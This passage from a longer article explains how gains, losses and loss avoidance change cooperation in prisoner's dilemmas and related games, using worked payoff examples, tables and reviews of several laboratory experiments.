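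In 1979, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed prospect theory, which offers a reason why zero might matter. According to the theory, people judge an outcome by how far it lies above or below a reference point, such as the money they already have. They are also loss averse, which means losing 10 dollars hurts more than winning 10 dollars pleases. Researchers used to assume that losses weigh about twice as much as gains, but recent meta-analyses have found a lower ratio (Kuper-Smith and Korn, 2025, *Loss avoidance during social interactions*).

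### Two games that differ only by a constant

Subtracting 1 from every payoff in a game with T = 3, R = 2, P = 0 and S = −1 gives a game with T = 2, R = 1, P = −1 and S = −2. In both games, g and ℓ are 0.5, and cooperation is risk dominant if δ is at least 0.5.

If players count every negative payoff double, only S changes in the first game, falling from −1 to −2. A player who cooperates with a defector then gives up 2 instead of 1, so ℓ rises to 1 while g stays at 0.5. The risk-dominance threshold rises to 1.5/2.5, or 0.6.

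In the second game P falls to −2 and S to −4. Cooperating with a defector again lowers a player's payoff by 2 instead of 1, but mutual defection is also worse, so the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection grows from 2 to 3. This lowers g to 1/3 and raises ℓ only to 2/3. Their sum is still 1, so the threshold stays at 0.5. The δ at which cooperation becomes an equilibrium falls from 0.33 to 0.25.

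Kuper-Smith and Korn distinguish loss aversion from loss avoidance, in which every loss, however small, carries the same penalty on top of the money lost. The table compares the two in five versions of the game whose payoffs differ only by a constant. In the table, the penalty is 1 and a payoff of 0 does not count as a loss.

| Payoffs below zero | T, R, P, S | Risk-dominance threshold if losses count double | Threshold if each loss carries a penalty of 1 |
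|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5, 4, 2, 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| S | 3, 2, 0, −1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| P and S | 2, 1, −1, −2 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| R, P and S | 0, −1, −3, −4 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| All | −1, −2, −4, −5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

When every payoff is negative, neither kind of dislike changes the threshold, because doubling all four payoffs or subtracting 1 from each does not change g or ℓ. A fixed penalty helps cooperation most when only P and S are negative, because it makes mutual defection worse without increasing how much a player loses by cooperating with a defector instead of defecting. Hauk's students, who cooperated more when mutual defection lost them money, moved from the second version to the third. When the penalty applies to every payoff except T, defecting on a cooperator is the only way to avoid a loss, and g doubles from 0.5 to 1.

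### Why people may gamble over losses

Prospect theory also includes diminishing sensitivity, which means that the difference between losing $10 and losing $20 feels larger than the difference between losing $110 and losing $120. The same is true of gains. This makes people cautious when they stand to gain and more willing to gamble when they stand to lose.

Diminishing sensitivity does change g and ℓ when all payoffs are negative. The next table applies it to the first and last versions of the game above by replacing each payoff with the square root of its absolute value and keeping any minus sign. A square root is more curved than most studies find, but it makes the direction of the effect easy to see.

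| Game | g | ℓ | Equilibrium threshold | Risk-dominance threshold | Basin at δ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either, at face value | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| All gains | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.21 |
| All losses | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.15 |

In the game with gains, T and R are both large, so the difference between them feels small. In the game with losses, they are the two smallest losses, so the same difference feels large. The difference between P and S feels large with gains and small with losses. Moving from gains to losses therefore swaps the values of g and ℓ.

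Raub and Snijders (1997), in *Gains, Losses, and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas and Collective Action*, showed that with utility of this shape the conditions for cooperation are stricter over losses, as the column of equilibrium thresholds shows. But the basin of Always Defect is smaller over losses, because a player who doubts the partner risks less by cooperating first. So when all payoffs are losses, the standard theory predicts less cooperation, while the theory of strategic uncertainty predicts more if δ is high enough for cooperation to be risk dominant.

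### Less cooperation when every outcome is a loss

In *Differences in cooperation between social dilemmas of gain and loss*, Sun, Guo and colleagues (2021) had 237 people in China play four dilemmas with positive payoffs and four copies with negative payoffs. In one pair, T, R, P and S were 16, 12, 8 and 4 yuan in the positive game and −4, −8, −12 and −16 yuan in the negative one. Everyone received a fee of 40 yuan, plus or minus the result of one randomly chosen game.

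On average, people cooperated 50 per cent of the time over gains and 36 per cent over losses. The gap was similar when the amounts were larger and when K was 2/3 instead of 1/3. The gap also did not depend on people comparing gain and loss games. In a second study, each of 264 people saw only one game, and 58 per cent cooperated over gains and 44 per cent over losses.

Loss aversion does not seem to be why people cooperated less over losses. In a third study, Sun and colleagues used gambles to measure each person's loss aversion, and the gap in cooperation between gains and losses was no larger among more loss-averse people. In a separate task, people divided money between themselves and the partner, and they chose the selfish division 63 per cent of the time over losses, compared with 48 per cent over gains. They also expected more defection from their partners over losses (64 per cent)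 than over gains (55 per cent). According to the researchers' statistical analysis, selfishness explains most of the fall in cooperation, partly because selfish people expect others to be selfish too.

Another possibility is that people cooperate less when they are poorer. With the 40-yuan fee, a player takes home 44 to 56 yuan from the first game above, but only 24 to 36 yuan from its copy with losses. Sun and colleagues tested this possibility with another 521 people. With the same fee for everyone, 57 per cent cooperated when the payoffs were gains and 40 per cent when they were losses. When players facing losses got a larger fee, so that final pay was the same in both versions, the rates were 47 and 41 per cent, and the difference was no longer significant.

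Sun and colleagues take this to mean that cooperation responds to real changes in outcomes but not to changes in presentation. The data don't establish this, because the 18-point and 6-point gaps do not differ significantly from each other (p = 0.17). Still, two earlier studies that kept final pay equal (De Dreu and McCusker, 1997; de Heus and colleagues, 2010) also found no overall difference in the prisoner's dilemma.

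### More cooperation in the traveler's dilemma

Ispano and Schwardmann found the opposite effect in a different game. In the traveler's dilemma, two players each claim an amount of money, here between 3 and 8 euros. Both receive the lower of the two claims, and the player who claimed more pays 3 euros to the one who claimed less. Each wants to claim slightly less than the other, so in the only Nash equilibrium both claim 3, although each would earn 8 if both claimed 8.

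In the loss version, claims ran from −8 to −3 euros, and players paid their losses out of 11 euros in cash they received at the start. Any pair of choices therefore led to the same final pay as in the gain version. The players were students in Toulouse, who met a new partner in each period. The first experiment had 66 players in these two versions. After five periods, the average claim was 3.51 euros in the gain version and the equivalent of 4.96 euros in the loss version.

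A second experiment, with 78 students, lasted ten periods. Claims were again higher in the loss version at first, but the difference disappeared by the last two periods, when most people in both versions had learned to claim the minimum.

The second experiment also tested three explanations for the extra "cooperation". Students who faced losses chose riskier lotteries, and they answered 4.2 of 8 questions about the game correctly, compared with 5.9 for students who faced gains. They were no more generous when dividing money with a stranger. Ispano and Schwardmann conclude that losses make people bolder and more prone to mistakes. Some of the extra "cooperation" was therefore confusion, since a player who misunderstands the game is unlikely to choose the lowest claim.

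To see why boldness helps, suppose the partner will claim either 3 or 6.10 euros. A player who claims 3 ends up with 3 or 6 euros, and a player who claims 6 ends up with 0 or 9. A risk-neutral player should claim 6 if the partner is more than 50 per cent likely to make the high claim. With the median curvature in a review that Kuper-Smith and Korn cite, that threshold is about 56 per cent for gains and 48 per cent for losses.

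Risk matters here because the best claim depends on what the partner does. In a single prisoner's dilemma, where defecting is always best for a selfish player, a taste for risk gives no reason to cooperate. This is one reason the result may not carry over to the games Sun and colleagues used. The result also depends on the size of the penalty. When Ispano and Schwardmann cut the penalty from 3 euros to 50 cents, people claimed slightly less when facing losses than when facing gains.

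### Avoiding any loss at all

Most of these studies compared games in which every payoff was positive with games in which every payoff was negative. Kuper-Smith and Korn also tested the three versions in between, which mixed positive and negative payoffs. In their four experiments, 1,736 people each made one choice in a single-round prisoner's dilemma with hypothetical payoffs. In the last two experiments, participants made choices in other games first.

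The next table gives the average amount by which defecting beats cooperating in each of the five example games if the partner is equally likely to do either. These amounts matter only for people who have some other reason to cooperate and weigh it against the money. The last column gives the cooperation rates among the 603 people in the sixth experiment, which used the same five kinds of payoffs. The rates marked "about" follow from the combined rates that Kuper-Smith and Korn report.

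| Payoffs below zero | Advantage of defecting if losses count double | Advantage if each loss carries a penalty of 1 | Cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 68% |
| S | 1.5 | 1.5 | about 53% |
| P and S | 1.5 | 1 | about 76% |
| R, P and S | 2 | 1.5 | 25% |
| All | 2 | 1 | 54% |

In the last two rows, cooperation was twice as high when every payoff was negative as when a defector could still avoid a loss. Loss aversion alone predicts no difference between these rows. Loss avoidance predicts the low rates in the second and fourth rows. This pattern appeared in all four experiments, and in the other three, cooperation in those two versions was 13 to 25 percentage points lower than in the rest.

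People behaved as loss avoidance predicts, even when that meant cooperating more. In Chicken, when mutual defection was the only outcome below zero, a player could rule out a loss by cooperating, and 91 per cent did. When a player could avoid a loss only by defecting on a cooperator, 49 per cent cooperated. In the Stag Hunt, where mutual cooperation pays the most, 99 per cent cooperated when mutual cooperation was the only outcome without a loss, and 77 per cent did when the only loss came from cooperating alone. A repetition found a smaller difference, 87 against 74 per cent.

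The evidence on loss aversion was less consistent. In the sixth and seventh experiments, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma was 14 points lower when the payoffs were losses than when they were gains, about the same gap Sun and colleagues found. But in the Stag Hunt, people cooperated more when the two lowest payoffs were negative than when all four had the same sign, which is the opposite of what loss aversion predicts.

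Concern for the partner may explain that result, and also the high 76 per cent rate in the table. When P and S are the only losses, cooperating guarantees the partner a gain and defecting guarantees the partner a loss. But this concern has limits. When only T was positive, three quarters of people defected, although defecting still guaranteed the partner a loss.

Loss avoidance may also explain some of the older evidence for loss aversion. Ert and Erev (2013), in *On the descriptive value of loss aversion in decisions under risk*, list six features of experiments that make people appear loss averse. These include high stakes and choices in which the option a loss-averse person would pick is also the one most likely to bring a positive outcome. Kuper-Smith and Korn's games involved no real money, so they provide little evidence about how people treat large losses.

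A loss may also hurt more because of who caused it. *Betrayal is worse than loss during cooperation* compares two gambles in which a player can double a stake or lose half of it. Chance decides the outcome of one, while a partner decides the other and keeps what the player loses. People were less willing to take the risk with a partner. Reviewers for the journal eLife objected that the partner's earnings also differed between the two tasks, so dislike of betrayal may not be the only cause. The partners also weren't real, because the researchers had generated the chances of cooperation at random.

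### Losses in repeated games

Kuper-Smith and Korn's first three experiments used repeated play and real money. The 114 participants sat in groups of six, and each played 60 rounds with each of the other five. The payoff table changed every three or five rounds. Participants earned 9 euros an hour, and their choices could add or subtract at most 2 euros in the first experiment and 5 euros in the other two.

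Loss avoidance had much less effect here. In the first experiment, cooperation was 47 per cent when only S was negative or only T was positive, and 50 per cent in the other versions. There was no difference in the second experiment and a significant one in the third. With all three combined, the effect was small but clear. Players repeated their partner's last move 79 per cent of the time, so other factors could have little effect on their choices. In *Losses and gains in social dilemmas*, a doctoral thesis based on the same experiments, Kuper-Smith (2023) concludes that the effects can be quite large, especially in short interactions.

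Turning every payoff negative did not reduce cooperation in these repeated games. In the first experiment, cooperation was 54 per cent when payoffs were losses and 47 per cent when they were gains. There was no significant difference in the other two.

*The emergence of cooperation in the loss domain* (Suchon, 2025) reports a clearer effect in indefinitely repeated games. In the loss version, payoffs were negative and were deducted from an initial endowment, so any strategy had the same expected earnings as in the gain version. Suchon varied R and the expected length of the game so that cooperation was impossible in equilibrium, possible but rare in past experiments, or possible and common. People cooperated more in the loss version under all of these conditions.

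Players who faced losses tried cooperation more often, but they punished defection more strongly and did not easily return to cooperating afterwards. Presenting the payoffs as losses therefore had a different effect from raising ℓ, which should also make players slower to forgive but should make fewer of them cooperate in the first place.

The smaller basin under diminishing sensitivity could explain why players were more willing to start cooperating, but not why they also cooperated more where cooperation was not an equilibrium, since the basin there is 1 with or without losses. The kind of confusion Ispano and Schwardmann measured might have contributed, or players may have wanted to spare each other a loss.

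van Assen and Snijders (2010), in *The effect of nonlinear utility on behaviour in repeated prisoner’s dilemmas*, tried to measure the preferences behind such choices directly. They first worked out that risk aversion should make cooperation easier to sustain, and that loss aversion should do the same in games with both positive and negative payoffs. The example with P and S below zero shows why, since counting losses double lowers its equilibrium threshold from 0.33 to 0.25. They then measured participants' utility and had them play several indefinitely repeated dilemmas. Risk-averse people did cooperate more, and loss-averse people possibly did. There was no evidence that diminishing sensitivity to gains, measured by the curvature of utility, made any difference.

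This is compatible with Ispano and Schwardmann's finding that bolder players cooperated more, because caution has different effects in the two games. In the traveler's dilemma, a cautious player can always fall back on the lowest claim. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, caution can either encourage or discourage cooperation. In the example with gains, diminishing sensitivity lowers g from 0.50 to 0.40, which makes cheating less attractive, but raises ℓ from 0.50 to 0.71, which makes cooperating first seem riskier. A cautious player should therefore cooperate more than a bold one if they trust their partner, and less if they don't.

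This reasoning assumes that people value each round's payoff separately. If they instead value their total payoff from the whole supergame, risk aversion can make cooperation less attractive.

### Money that players have only just received

People can lose money in an experiment only if they have some to begin with, and the starting sum can change what they do. In an experiment by Sorensen (2018), *Creating a Domain of Losses in the Laboratory*, groups of six played a game modelled on vaccination. Each player could pay 7 units for a safe option, which also protected the others, or take a gamble that became worse as more people chose it. Players started each round with either 25 or 7 units, so the safe option left them with either 18 or nothing. The gamble could leave players who started with 7 units anywhere from 5 units ahead to 4.70 behind.

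The two versions differ only by a constant of 18, but in the first round 40 per cent of players with the larger sum chose the safe option, compared with 13 per cent of those with the smaller sum. After five rounds the difference had disappeared. When the game restarted, a similar difference appeared in the first round (60 and 33 per cent) and disappeared in the same way.

Here, facing losses made people less cooperative because the option that helped others was the safe one. In the traveler's dilemma, the cooperative choice was the riskier one, and losses made people more cooperative. In De Heus and colleagues' experiment on Chicken, where defecting is the riskier choice, people defected more when facing losses. All three results are consistent with losses making people more willing to take risks.

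### Which contradictions disappear

The table sorts the main comparisons. The baseline is games in which all payoffs were positive, except in the rows on partial losses, where it is the other versions of the same game. "Equal pay" means that a larger starting sum made up for the losses.

| Study | Play | Payoffs below zero | Equal pay | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Single | All | No | Lower |
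| Sun and colleagues | Single | All | Yes | No clear difference |
| Kuper-Smith and Korn | Single | All | Hypothetical | Lower in two of three experiments |
| Kuper-Smith and Korn | Single | Only S, or all but T | Hypothetical | Lower |
| Ispano and Schwardmann | Traveler's dilemma, new partners | All | Yes | Higher at first |
| Kuper-Smith and Korn | Repeated | All | No | Higher in one of three experiments |
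| Kuper-Smith and Korn | Repeated | Only S, or all but T | No | Slightly lower |
| Suchon | Repeated | All | Yes | Higher |

Differences in final pay account for much of the disagreement about single prisoner's dilemmas. Cooperation fell when losses left people poorer, or would have if the payoffs had been real, but it did not fall detectably when a larger fee made up for the losses. This may also explain why Sun and colleagues' participants became more selfish over losses while Ispano and Schwardmann's did not, since only Ispano and Schwardmann equalised final pay.

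Someone who dislikes losing, whatever the amount, has no reason to treat a game where every outcome is a loss differently from one where every outcome is a gain. Earlier studies that compared only these two kinds of game and found no effect are therefore compatible with the strong effects that Kuper-Smith and Korn found in games where only some outcomes are losses.

The results from repeated games are harder to reconcile. Suchon found more cooperation over losses than over gains in every condition, while Kuper-Smith and Korn found this in only one of three experiments. Only Suchon equalised final pay, which may explain the difference. But Kuper-Smith and Korn's participants also switched between gains and losses every few rounds, for small sums, and may have stopped paying attention to which they were playing for.

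None of these studies varied whether people had earned the money they stood to lose, so that can't explain any of these differences. Sun and colleagues, Ispano and Schwardmann, and Suchon all gave players the starting sum, and the nearest thing to earned money is the hourly wage in Kuper-Smith and Korn's repeated games. Richard Thaler and Eric Johnson showed in 1990 that people gamble more freely with money they have just won. If the same is true of money an experimenter has just given them, players may have risked cooperation more readily than a shop owner would with years of savings at stake.
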